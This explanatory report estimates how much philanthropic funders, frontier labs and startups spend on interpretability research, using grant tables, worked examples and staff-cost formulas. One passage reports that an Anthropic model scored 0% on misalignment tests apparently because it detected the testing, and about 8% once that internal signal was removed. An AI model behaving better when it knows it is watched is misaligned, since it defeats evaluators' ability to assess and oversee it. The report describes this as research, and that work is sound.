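# Estimating relative spending on interpretability by philanthropy, frontier labs and startups

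## What counts as interpretability spending

Interpretability research studies the internal workings of a neural network to explain how it produces its behaviour. A neural network, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists of millions or billions of numbers that a training process adjusts until the outputs are right. Developers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei compares this process to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but can't dictate the exact shape. Interpretability researchers try to work out how the resulting network works. For example, when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's researchers can trace an internal signal for "Dallas" that sets off one for "Texas", which combines with "capital"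 to produce "Austin".

Philanthropic funders, frontier labs and venture-backed startups all pay for interpretability research. How much each spends is hard to establish because people disagree about which research counts as interpretability, and because the dollar amounts in public announcements measure different things.

### The narrow and the broad meaning

Much of the disagreement concerns the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace it to Chris Olah, who coined it in 2020 while at OpenAI. Olah wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. By 2021 he and several colleagues had moved to Anthropic, where they described the goal as reverse engineering a network's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. The narrow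 meaning of the phrase covers only this kind of reverse engineering.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for interpretability research. The work must engage with the model's internals, and it must support causal claims, so researchers have to intervene on some component (by switching it off, say) and see what changes. Much respectable work fails this test, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs without examining the internals. A probe, a small classifier that reads some property off the network's internal activity, meets the first requirement but shows only that the information is present. If researchers then use what the probe found to alter the model's behaviour, the work passes.

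The broad meaning of "mechanistic" covers any method that explains or reads a model's internals, with or without a causal claim. It includes probes but still excludes red-teaming. Saphra and Wiegreffe found both meanings in use, along with two looser ones that have little to do with method. Some people use "mechanistic" for any work from the community that formed around Olah's programme, and others use it for the whole field of interpretability.

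The definition of interpretability can move an entire team in or out of the count. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on complete reverse engineering as its goal. The team said its new approach was no longer mechanistic interpretability but "something broader".

One of the team's own examples shows how much the wording of the definition affects what counts. Anthropic had tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted the internal signal associated with that detection, the rate rose to about 8%. Because the researchers changed the model's behaviour by intervening on its internals, the work seems to meet the criterion that Barez and colleagues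 propose. Yet it didn't require anyone to reverse-engineer how the model detects tests. A definition that required reverse engineering would exclude the project, and might also exclude much of the DeepMind team's current budget.

The broad definition is better for comparing spending because funders and labs don't separate out the work that meets the narrow one. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, made a two-year grant to Harvard for research on "interpretability, controllability, and safety", with no split among the three. Anthropic says its interpretability team has moved from mapping internal mechanisms towards applying its methods to real models. Outsiders don't have the information to divide that team's payroll into mechanistic and other work.

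Whichever definition the estimate uses, it has to apply equally to philanthropy, frontier labs and startups. Comparing only a foundation's grants for mechanistic interpretability with spending on a lab's entire interpretability team would understate philanthropy's share.

Project labels are also an unreliable guide. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that researchers who had studied the internals of language models for years began to call their work "mechanistic" partly because the term attracted grants and attention. If they are right, some of the field's apparent growth is an older line of work under a new name, and a search of grant titles for "mechanistic" will miss similar research from before the term became popular.

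### Who pays, and why anyone compares them

Philanthropic funders make grants to universities, nonprofits and individual researchers. The largest in AI safety is Open Philanthropy, whose main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They employ interpretability researchers and pay them from their general budgets.

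Interpretability startups, such as Goodfire, hope to turn interpretability research into products. Investors fund them in exchange for a share of the company.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The old name is correct for anything it did before then, including most of the grants at issue here. The organisation also opened its programmes to other donors. Across all its causes, it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the announcement. So a grant from Coefficient Giving is no longer necessarily Good Ventures' money, and anyone who adds up donors and grantmakers separately may count it twice.

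People compare these funders mainly to judge how much philanthropy has mattered since companies and investors began to pay. Coefficient Giving says that it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security from 2015. It argues that donors should keep funding the field because companies will spend too little on safety. A company that advances AI capabilities is rewarded quickly, it reasons, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on other people.

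Amodei gives some reason to doubt that this holds for interpretability. He writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers will pay for an explanation of a decision, and that competitors who dislike this prospect should invest more themselves. If interpretability is profitable, companies have a reason to fund it without help from charity. But funding research for profit tends to favor what customers want, which could leave much of the safety work undone. Amodei also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field, which suggests that he did not think the market was already funding it adequately.

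Spending figures bear on this argument but can't settle it. Coefficient Giving chooses causes partly by "neglectedness", meaning how few resources a cause already attracts, and as the organisation words it, only philanthropic resources count. On that reading, interpretability could look neglected even if labs were spending many times what donors give. A donor who wants to know what the next dollar will add should surely consider lab spending too, at least where the labs publish their results.

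A three-way comparison leaves out governments and universities, which also pay for interpretability. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook that national statisticians use to measure research and development, lists both among its five sources of research money. If philanthropy supplied a fifth of the three-way total, it would therefore supply less than a fifth of the field's money.

Author lists don't help much to fill this gap. An affiliation shows where someone works, but the money for the post may come from elsewhere. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), for example, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits, Harvard and MIT.

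### Three kinds of money

A grant commits money, often for several years. Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended $1,095,017 over two years for David Bau's work on interpreting language models (*Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024*, 2024). Counting the whole sum under 2024 would overstate spending that year and understate it the next.

A lab's interpretability spending is an operating cost within a much larger budget, and labs usually don't announce it. Anthropic lists interpretability among seven teams whose work it presents, but gives no budget or headcount for any of them. An outsider has to count the people working on interpretability and multiply by a guess at what each one costs.

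A venture round is capital that a company has raised but not yet spent. The company may spend it over several years, and much of it may go to things other than research, such as sales staff or a product.

Suppose a foundation announces a three-year, $12 million grant to a university interpretability group. In the same week, a startup announces a $12 million venture round. Meanwhile, a frontier lab announces nothing but employs a team of ten at $1.2 million per person per year. A comparison would list all three at $12 million.

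| Payer | Headline figure | Annual spending | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | $12 million grant | $4 million | The group spends the money evenly over three years, all of it on interpretability |
| Startup | $12 million round | $6 million | The money lasts two years, and all of it goes on interpretability |
| Frontier lab | Ten people at $1.2 million each | $12 million | All ten work on interpretability all year, and $1.2 million is the right cost per person |

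The grant requires the weakest assumption because the foundation has published how long it runs. Even so, a new group that hires slowly might spend $2 million in the first year and $5 million in each of the next two.

The estimate for the startup depends almost entirely on guesswork. A funding announcement doesn't show how long the money will last. Annual spending is $8 million if it lasts eighteen months, $6 million if it lasts two years, and $4 million if it lasts three. The estimate also depends on how much of that spending goes to interpretability. If half goes to sales and ordinary engineering, the two-year figure falls to $3 million.

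Salaries are already annual, so the lab estimate needs no adjustment for time period, but the headcount and the cost per person are uncertain. If only seven of the ten people work on interpretability, the figure drops to $8.4 million. The $1.2 million per person is the full cost of employment, including taxes, benefits, office and support. It excludes the computing used for research, so the true total would be higher.

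On the assumptions in the table, the three payers spend a total of $22 million a year. The lab supplies about 55% of this, the startup 27% and the foundation 18%, although someone who compared only the headlines would conclude that they contribute equally. The gap widens with time. Over three years the lab spends $36 million, while the foundation and the startup spend $12 million each, unless someone gives them or their grantees more money.

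### Annual spending and full-time equivalents

The comparison uses two common units. The first is annual spending, the money used for interpretability in one calendar year. This follows the OECD's approach, which measures research by what an organisation spends on performing it during a set period, whatever the source of the funds. Under the OECD's rules, a grant counts in the years when the recipient spends it, regardless of when the money arrived.

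The OECD strongly recommends collecting research spending figures from whoever performs the research. The performer knows whether the money was spent on research and in which year, while a funder often knows only what it promised. For interpretability, however, the best public records are funders' grant announcements. Any estimate of annual spending therefore has to infer probable spending from the amounts promised, and errors in that inference carry over into the estimate.

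A three-way comparison has to depart from the OECD's rules in one respect. Statisticians treat venture capital as a company's internal funds, like its profits, so a national survey would group startups with frontier labs as businesses paying for their own research. That is sensible for national accounts, but this comparison needs to separate them to show whether outside investors have begun to fund work that donors and labs used to support.

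The other unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work for a year or the same amount split among several people. The OECD calculates it by dividing the hours actually spent on research by the hours in a normal working year. A professor who spends 30% of the year on interpretability counts as 0.3 FTE. An engineer who works full-time on a lab's interpretability team from July through December counts as 0.5, and a colleague who spends 40% of their time on it for half the year counts as 0.2. Together, these three people make one FTE. No one can count as more than one FTE, however many projects list their name.

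Both units are useful because the cost of a person differs enormously between payers, so no single rate converts money into FTEs. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that a researcher costs $200,000 a year at the university and $500,000 at the startup. The foundation, which spends the least, then funds the most people. Its $4 million pays for 20 FTEs, compared with 12 for the startup's $6 million and 10 for the lab's $12 million.

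## Philanthropic grants for interpretability

Open Philanthropy published its grants in an online database, so anyone can try to add up what it gave for interpretability. They first have to exclude the impact investments listed in the same database, because a stake in a company isn't a grant. Then they have to pick out the interpretability grants, decide how much general support (money for an organisation as a whole) to include, and spread multi-year grants over the years in which recipients spend them.

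Estimates of philanthropic spending on interpretability depend most on which grants they include. People using largely the same records have reached totals from $1 million to $111 million.

### Picking out the grants

At least eight Open Philanthropy grants have "interpretability" in the title. Together they come to $7.1 million.

| Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Stated term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern University (David Bau) | November 2022 | $562,128 | Two years |
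| Northeastern University (postdoc for Sam Marks) | September 2023 | $116,072 | None |
| EleutherAI (Nora Belrose) | November 2023 | $2,642,273 | Four years |
| Harvard University (Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas) | January 2024 | $1,000,000 | Two years |
| Northeastern University (David Bau) | 2024 | $1,095,017 | Two years |
| Stanford University (Christopher Potts) | April 2025 | $743,500 | None |
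| PAIR (Atticus Geiger) | Date unconfirmed | $737,000 | Two years |
| Leap Labs | Date unconfirmed | $230,000 | None |

Open Philanthropy gave the largest grant to EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, to pay for Belrose's research and for other researchers she hires. Bau's lab received three grants. The smallest, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, paid for one postdoctoral position.

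Even these grants don't pay only for interpretability research. Open Philanthropy funded the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group (PAIR) to write course materials and run a mentorship programme as well as to do research. The Harvard grant also covers controllability and safety, according to *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that copies grant records from funders and checks some of them. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* describes the money for Potts as a gift with no end date.

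The Leap Labs grant is harder to classify. Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* reproduces Open Philanthropy's description, which emphasises "model agnostic" interpretability, meaning methods that work on any kind of model. Such methods often treat the model as a black box, so some of this work might not count as interpretability under a definition that requires researchers to examine the model's internals. The grant is only $230,000, so including or excluding it makes little difference to the estimate.

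Other searches of the same records give very different totals. Only the PAIR grant and the one for Marks contain the word "mechanistic", and they add up to about $850,000. Searching descriptions as well as titles for "interpretability" adds a $23.6 million grant to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, because interpretability is one of the subjects it teaches. The total is then $30.8 million. The same search also finds a pooled award of $16.6 million to a group of researchers, a quarter of whom work on interpretability. Including the whole award would bring the total to $47.4 million.

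A keyword search can also miss relevant work. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $1,557,000 to Timaeus, a research nonprofit, for operating expenses. According to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, the group uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, to understand how a model's training data and architecture determine the way it generalises. Many people in the field would call this interpretability, but the word doesn't appear in the description.

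### Three published totals

In July 2026 a user of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, posted a dataset on the history of the field. It itemises 79 grants from governments and philanthropists, worth $763.6 million in total. Only $1.04 million of this is listed under interpretability.

That figure can't be the total for the field, since the EleutherAI grant alone was about two and a half times as large. Either the dataset omits that grant or its author filed it under another topic.

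The $1.04 million figure may be the sum of three smaller grants. PAIR received $737,000 and Leap Labs $230,000, and the Longterm Wiki lists the grant for Marks at $72,000, for a total of $1,039,000. But Open Philanthropy's page gives $116,072 for Marks, which would raise the total to $1.08 million. So the author probably counted these three grants and took the Marks amount from the wiki or the wiki's source. Other combinations of grants could produce the same sum, so this is only a guess, but the figure is too low either way.

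A list compiled mainly by looking for large sums will miss most of what philanthropists gave for interpretability, because they gave it in small amounts. The 79 entries in this list average nearly $10 million each, and some are the budgets of whole government institutes. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders updated in January 2025.

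The Longterm Wiki's $111 million total for interpretability has the opposite problem, because it includes grants to fight malaria and schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. The wiki's copy of Coefficient Giving's records has 2,625 entries, on everything from air quality in India to housing advocacy in Washington State. Presumably an automatic step assigned topics to these entries and mislabeled some. A few such mistakes can greatly inflate the total, because global health grants can run to many millions of dollars, while the largest named interpretability grant is $2.6 million.

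The wiki also gives $1.6 million for mechanistic interpretability, which is more sensible but too low as an estimate for interpretability in general. Open Philanthropy's description of the EleutherAI grant refers to "AI interpretability", and its descriptions of Bau's larger grants refer to interpreting large language models. Much of this work might qualify as mechanistic, but none of the descriptions uses that word, so whether a grant gets the narrower label depends on the phrase a grant officer chose.

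Manifund, a crowdfunding platform, runs a newer grants database called Trace. In August 2026, it drew on more than twenty sources, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and tax filings. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the topic tags and that they may be inaccurate. Trace also includes Manifund's best guesses for funders that don't report their donations. It can help find grants that a search of one funder's site would miss, but someone still has to read the descriptions before adding up the amounts.

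### Whether attention has outrun funding

The author of the LessWrong dataset draws a striking conclusion from the $1.04 million: scientific attention to interpretability is about 37 times what its funding would predict. The calculation starts with the average number of papers per grant dollar across AI safety topics. Multiplying this average by a topic's grant money gives the number of papers one would expect, and dividing the actual number by the expected number gives the ratio:

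ratio = papers on the topic ÷ (average papers per dollar × grant money for the topic)

Most of the supposed gap comes from missing grants. Grant money is in the denominator, so an undercount inflates the ratio proportionally. Replacing $1.04 million with the $7.1 million of named grants, with everything else unchanged, cuts the ratio from 37 to about 5. Adding a plausible share of general support, as in the loose count below, lowers it to about 1.5.

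A ratio of 5 doesn't show that interpretability researchers are short of money, because the paper count includes work by people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities, whose salaries mostly don't come from philanthropic grants. If a frontier lab doubled its interpretability team and published twice as much, the ratio would go up and interpretability would look more underfunded.

The average is a poor standard too, because it includes governance, where grants often pay for policy work that produces few technical papers. That lowers the average number of papers per dollar and makes almost any technical topic look underfunded. The two halves of the ratio also use different definitions, since the author counted papers by searching for terms such as "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" and "probing", but classified the grants by hand.

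Interpretability research grew quickly, from 69 papers in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Named grants don't seem to have grown nearly as fast. This could mean that philanthropy fell behind, but it could also mean that labs and universities paid for most of the growth.

### Requests for proposals

Open Philanthropy gave out some of its interpretability money through open competitions, which makes that money harder to count. In 2021 it invited proposals for AI alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems, offering up to $1 million for a maximum of two years. Chris Olah wrote the call's section on interpretability (Bergal, 2021).

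Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients of awards made in April 2022, totaling $16,604,737. Six are listed under interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli, Roger Grosse and Yonatan Belinkov. Individual amounts aren't given. The six received about $4.2 million between them if all 24 awards were equal, and at most $6 million if the $1 million limit held for each of them.

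Even $4.2 million would make this the largest single commitment to interpretability in Open Philanthropy's records, well ahead of the one to EleutherAI. But a strict count has to leave it out, because none of the six has a published amount.

The total has also changed over time. An early version of the page, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, gave it as $14,459,002, and another version gave $15,700,072. The latest figure dates from May 2025, three years after the awards, and a 2022 count that was never updated would understate the whole award by about $2.1 million. Ganguli and Belinkov joined the list of names, while Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, whom the early version had grouped with Bau and Grosse, dropped off it.

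Open Philanthropy ran a bigger competition in 2025. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, on anything from credits for using AI models to seed funding for new organisations. The *TAIS RFP* (2025) describes 21 research areas, with stars on those Open Philanthropy was most eager to fund. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, sorts the 21 areas into five groups, one of which is interpretability and "white-box" techniques (those that use a model's internals).

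If the five groups split the $40 million equally, interpretability would get $8 million, more than the eight named grants combined. But there's no reason to expect equal shares, and Open Philanthropy may have spent more or less than it planned. Granted AI reports that the programme "committed" the $40 million, but Open Philanthropy had only said that it expected to spend that much. Until someone matches the competition to individual grants, the $8 million mainly indicates how much funding the list of named grants might leave out.

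The gap may be much larger for 2026. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. It gives no figure for interpretability. The named interpretability grants from 2024 come to about 1% of that year's total, and the one from 2025 to about 0.2%. Unlisted or unlabelled grants seem more likely to explain most of this drop than a real fall in interpretability's share. If 1% of a $1 billion budget went to interpretability in 2026, that would be $10 million, more than the total of the named grants in the table above.

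Another funder besides Coefficient Giving is Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that supports scientific research. It invited proposals for a pilot programme on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* (2026) offers $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years, with a deadline in May 2026. Ten awards would total $3 million to $10 million. The programme has interpretability in its name, which is unusual, so its grants should be easy to find once Schmidt Sciences publishes them.

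### General support

General support grants are the largest source of uncertainty for earlier years. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021, $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. These grants total $25.4 million, more than three times the value of the named interpretability grants.

Some of it certainly paid for interpretability. In 2022 Redwood researchers reverse-engineered how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". But Redwood was also training classifiers to withstand hostile inputs, and by 2023 it had turned towards AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that can't be trusted. Interpretability's share was probably higher in 2022 than in 2023, but its size is a guess because the grants don't divide the money by research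 area.

Redwood would add $2.5 million to the count at 10% and $12.7 million at 50%. The difference between those two guesses is larger than the whole strict count.

MATS offers talks, workshops and research mentorship in alignment, interpretability and governance, so its funding can't all be counted as interpretability spending. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists a 2025 grant of $23,648,000 over two years, though the wiki flags this record as having failed a source check. An equal split among the three subjects would put about $7.9 million toward interpretability, but nothing suggests that MATS divides its places that way. Some of the money also pays for teaching, which isn't research spending even when the subject is interpretability.

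The loose count below uses an interpretability share of 25% for both Redwood and MATS. That was its share of the named recipients in the 2021 competition, the one case where Open Philanthropy sorted a large batch of technical safety grants by research direction. This is weak evidence about Redwood and even weaker evidence about MATS, so the table also shows results for 10% and 50%.

Timaeus received a $1,557,000 grant for operating expenses, but nearly all its research concerns how training shapes what a model learns. The loose count therefore includes the whole grant, and the strict count excludes it.

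Philanthropic money can also be hard to trace when it goes into a government programme. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* notes that $5 million of this came from Open Philanthropy. The programme's call for proposals lists interpreting the internal logic of models as one of several topics. Neither count includes this funding, because the share that went to interpretability is unknown.

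### Smaller funders

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gives small grants, often to individuals. Its median AI safety grant is $25,000, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. It paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). Counting the grants is also harder because 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

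One easily identified interpretability grant gave Jessica Rumbelow $195,000 in April 2023 to start an organisation that would automate interpretability methods and eventually support itself by selling them. ARM Fund's page *Jessica Rumbelow* lists the grant, while the Longterm Wiki lists it under the LTFF, a related grantmaker. Anyone who combined the two lists without checking for duplicates would count it twice.

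The LTFF's small grants are unlikely to change the overall estimate much. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund spent about $4.3 million on AI safety in 2023. Even if a quarter of that went to interpretability, the grants would add only about $1.1 million. Some of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40% of its income in 2022, so a count should include either Open Philanthropy's donations to the fund or the fund's grants to researchers, but not both.

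The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, could matter more. It spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023, much of it to support whole organisations. For example, Apollo Research received $882,000 while it was working on both interpretability and tests for dangerous behaviour. If a tenth of SFF's AI safety money that year supported interpretability, that would be $3 million. Neither count includes this amount because the one-tenth share is hypothetical, but leaving SFF out makes both counts too low.

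### From awards to yearly spending

The remaining step is to turn awards into annual spending. If the EleutherAI grant is spread evenly from November 2023, it supplies about $110,000 in 2023, $660,000 in each of the next three years, and $550,000 in 2027. Counting by award date would put all $2.6 million in 2023. The strict count for 2023 is $3.0 million by award date and $0.6 million by estimated spending.

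The table spreads each grant with a stated term evenly by month from the award date. It counts the 2024 Northeastern grant from July, the midpoint of that year. For grants without a stated term, it uses one year for Marks and Rumbelow and two years for Stanford, in line with the other professors' grants. It counts Redwood's funding in the year of each award and Timaeus's in 2025. The loose count includes a quarter of the pooled April 2022 award, spread over two years.

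Different choices would move money between neighbouring years without changing the totals. Over the whole period, including money left for 2027, the strict count is $7.3 million and the loose count is $25.3 million. Most of the difference comes from Redwood, MATS and the pooled award, so a reader who disagrees with the 25% can easily redo the calculation. Each extra ten percentage points for MATS adds $1.2 million in 2026.

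The loose count dips in 2024, but it omits that year's Open Philanthropy grants to MATS and Redwood because neither amount is confirmed, so the dip isn't good evidence that funding fell. For Redwood, the LessWrong dataset gives only a combined figure of about $3.8 million that includes two other organisations. The strict count's decline in 2026 is even weaker evidence, because the count includes no new awards from that year and the decline reflects only older grants running down.

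All amounts are in millions of dollars. An asterisk marks years for which late reporting is likely to raise the figures substantially.

| Year | Strict: named grants only | Loose: general support at 25% | Loose: general support at 10% to 50% | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None found | None found | None found | Grants without interpretability in the title |
| 2021 | None found | 2.4 | 0.9 to 4.7 | Redwood's actual share |
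| 2022 | Under 0.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 to 7.0 | Individual amounts in the pooled award |
| 2023 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 to 5.3 | SFF grants |
| 2024* | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | General support awarded that year |
| 2025* | 2.0 | 5.5 | 4.3 to 7.5 | Awards from the $40 million competition |
| 2026* | 1.3 | 4.3 | 2.5 to 7.2 | All new awards |
| Year unconfirmed (PAIR and Leap Labs) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Award dates |

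## Staff costs of interpretability teams at frontier labs

Since frontier labs don't publish what they spend on interpretability, outsiders estimate it with a formula:

annual staff cost = number of people × average pay × overhead multiplier

For Anthropic alone, this formula can give anything from $10 million to $100 million a year. Part of the range comes from uncertainty about the team's size, since the last good figure is from April 2024. Much of the rest comes from stock awards, which now make up about two-thirds of Anthropic's spending on staff.

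### Where the inputs come from

The number of people should be an average over the year, in full-time equivalents (FTEs). A team that hires steadily and grows from 7 people in January to 17 in December averages about 12 FTEs. The best source is a statement from the lab. Without one, people count the names on the lab's papers or guess from how much it publishes.

Evidence on pay comes from job adverts and company accounts. Adverts usually give the salary range for one post, without a value for stock. Accounts include stock, but they cover everyone at the company.

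The formula requires mean pay, and using the median instead can be badly misleading. Suppose four researchers earn $300,000 each and a fifth earns $2 million. Multiplying the median of $300,000 by five gives a payroll of $1.5 million, but the real payroll is $3.2 million, which is five times the mean of $640,000.

The overhead multiplier turns pay into the full cost per person, excluding research computing. Labs don't publish a multiplier for their research teams, so people use one from nonprofits, whose US tax returns are public.

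### A 2023 estimate for all safety work

The best-known use of the formula is in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), where Stephen McAleese estimated the number of safety staff and their median salary at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture. Conjecture was much smaller than the other three and had raised $25 million from investors.

| Company | Safety staff | Median salary | Full cost per person | Annual cost |
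|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5 to 20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6 to 15 million |
| OpenAI | 5 to 20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9 to 20 million |
| Anthropic | 10 to 40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2 to 32 million |
| Conjecture | 5 to 15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2 to 5.5 million |
| All four | | | | $32 million (range $19 to 54 million) |

McAleese assumed that an employee costs about twice their salary. Taxes, health insurance and pensions add roughly 30%, and other expenses make up the rest. To estimate these other expenses, he looked at the tax returns of two AI safety nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. His multiplier of 2 is between these ratios, but two small nonprofits are weak evidence for staff costs at a company like Google.

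These expenses also include some computing costs, so an estimate that counts computing separately should use a lower multiplier. MIRI's 1.6 is probably the better guide, since much of its research was mathematical and needed little computing.

McAleese didn't apply the doubling consistently. Doubling Anthropic's $360,000 gives $720,000, but the table lists $600,000. Using $720,000 would raise Anthropic's share by a fifth.

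The range for the total also looks too narrow. The four low ends add up to about $12 million, and the four high ends to about $73 million. McAleese's range is only $19 to 54 million because he used Guesstimate, a tool that picks a random value from each range, adds the values up, and repeats this thousands of times. It rarely picks high values for all four companies at once. But the errors could easily be correlated. Someone who underestimates what safety researchers earn at OpenAI will probably underestimate it at Anthropic too.

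Even if the total is right, it covers all safety work, so it can't be used as a figure for interpretability. McAleese's examples include two kinds of work that are not interpretability. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way to train models on people's judgements, which he credits to OpenAI. The other is DeepMind's research on models that learn a different goal from the one their developers intended.

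Taking a fixed percentage of the $32 million wouldn't solve this, since interpretability's share surely differed between companies. It may have been large at Anthropic, where the interpretability team hired 10 people in 2023, as many as the low end of McAleese's range for the company's entire safety staff.

McAleese's model estimates what these teams would cost if they worked at nonprofits like Redwood or MIRI. That is a sensible way to compare companies with charities, but it leaves out pay in shares, which nonprofits can't offer and which has since become the largest part of Anthropic's pay.

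### Anthropic's team

The best evidence on the size of any lab's interpretability team comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of research notes. In the April 2024 notes, Chris Olah and four colleagues wrote that the team had 17 people. It had hired 10 during 2023, was still hiring, and expected to grow substantially in 2024 and into 2025.

These numbers also give a rough estimate for 2023. If nobody left, the team had at most 7 people at the start of that year and at most 17 at the end, for an average of up to 12. At McAleese's $600,000 per person, the team would have cost up to about $7 million.

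Even the team's own count is imprecise. The same notes announced a working group on model designs that are easier to interpret. Its members would belong to both the interpretability team and the team that trains new models, so each might count as less than one FTE.

Later statements from Anthropic describe growth without giving a number. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, a job advert, calls the team "fast-growing" and says it is hiring engineers and scientists. The advert mentions work on tracing the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it dates from 2025 or later. Amodei wrote that the company was "doubling down" on interpretability.

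A figure of 50 people for Anthropic's team also circulates, but its record is marked "no published source". It may have started as a misreading of the paragraph that gives the team's size as 17, in which Olah and his colleagues also estimate that the whole field has perhaps 50 full-time positions.

A team size of 50 is about three times too high for 2024 but quite plausible for 2026. To grow from 17 people in April 2024 to 50 in October 2026, the team would have had to add about 13 a year, slightly more than it hired in 2023.

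Anthropic as a whole grew much faster than that, from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If the interpretability team had 20 people at the end of 2024 and kept pace with the company, it would now have over 110. It probably grew more slowly, because a company with fast-growing revenue also has to hire many people for sales, support and product work. Fifty people is a reasonable assumption for 2026, but it is not a count and might be too low.

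### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI seems to have published the size of its interpretability team. The only numbers available are McAleese's guesses that each had 5 to 20 safety staff in 2023. If those guesses were right, neither lab had more than 20 interpretability staff that year, but the guesses are almost no use for estimating team sizes in 2026.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists interpretability as one of seven safety groups at DeepMind, alongside groups working on topics such as risk assessment and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The groups could be very different sizes, so dividing DeepMind's safety staff by seven wouldn't give a useful estimate of its interpretability staff.

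Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has said a lot in public about the team's work, but apparently not how many people are on it. His account matters for a staff count because the team's work has changed. *Neel Nanda*, a profile on the website of the MATS training programme, dates his growing pessimism about ambitious reverse engineering to mid-2024. The team announced its move to "pragmatic" interpretability in December 2025, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the change took place over the previous year. An estimate that counts everyone on the team as a reverse engineer until the announcement would therefore be wrong for much of 2025.

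In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that researchers should test their methods on measurable tasks connected to a safety goal, and use a simple method when it works better than an elaborate one. The profile's examples of such goals include detecting deception and monitoring deployed systems for harmful behaviour.

An interpretability team's headcount depends on how mechanistic interpretability is defined. In a team of ten, for example, three people might reverse-engineer models, five might build probes or alter internal signals, and two might test models only by looking at their outputs. Three people would count under the narrow definition and eight under the broad one. Copying the number from an organisation chart would give ten.

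The broad definition can also include people on other teams, such as an engineer who builds a probe to catch jailbreaks. As labs start to use these methods in their products, such people will probably become more common, and the size of the official team will become a worse guide to how much interpretability work a lab does.

The evidence for OpenAI is even weaker. Amodei wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had "some interpretability efforts", but he runs a competitor and gave no numbers, so this shows little more than that such work existed.

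| Lab | Figure | Date | Basis | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17 people | April 2024 | Statement by the team | Estimates for 2024 |
| Anthropic | 50 people | Unclear | No published source | An assumption for 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 to 20, all safety staff | 2023 | McAleese's guess | A rough ceiling for 2023 |
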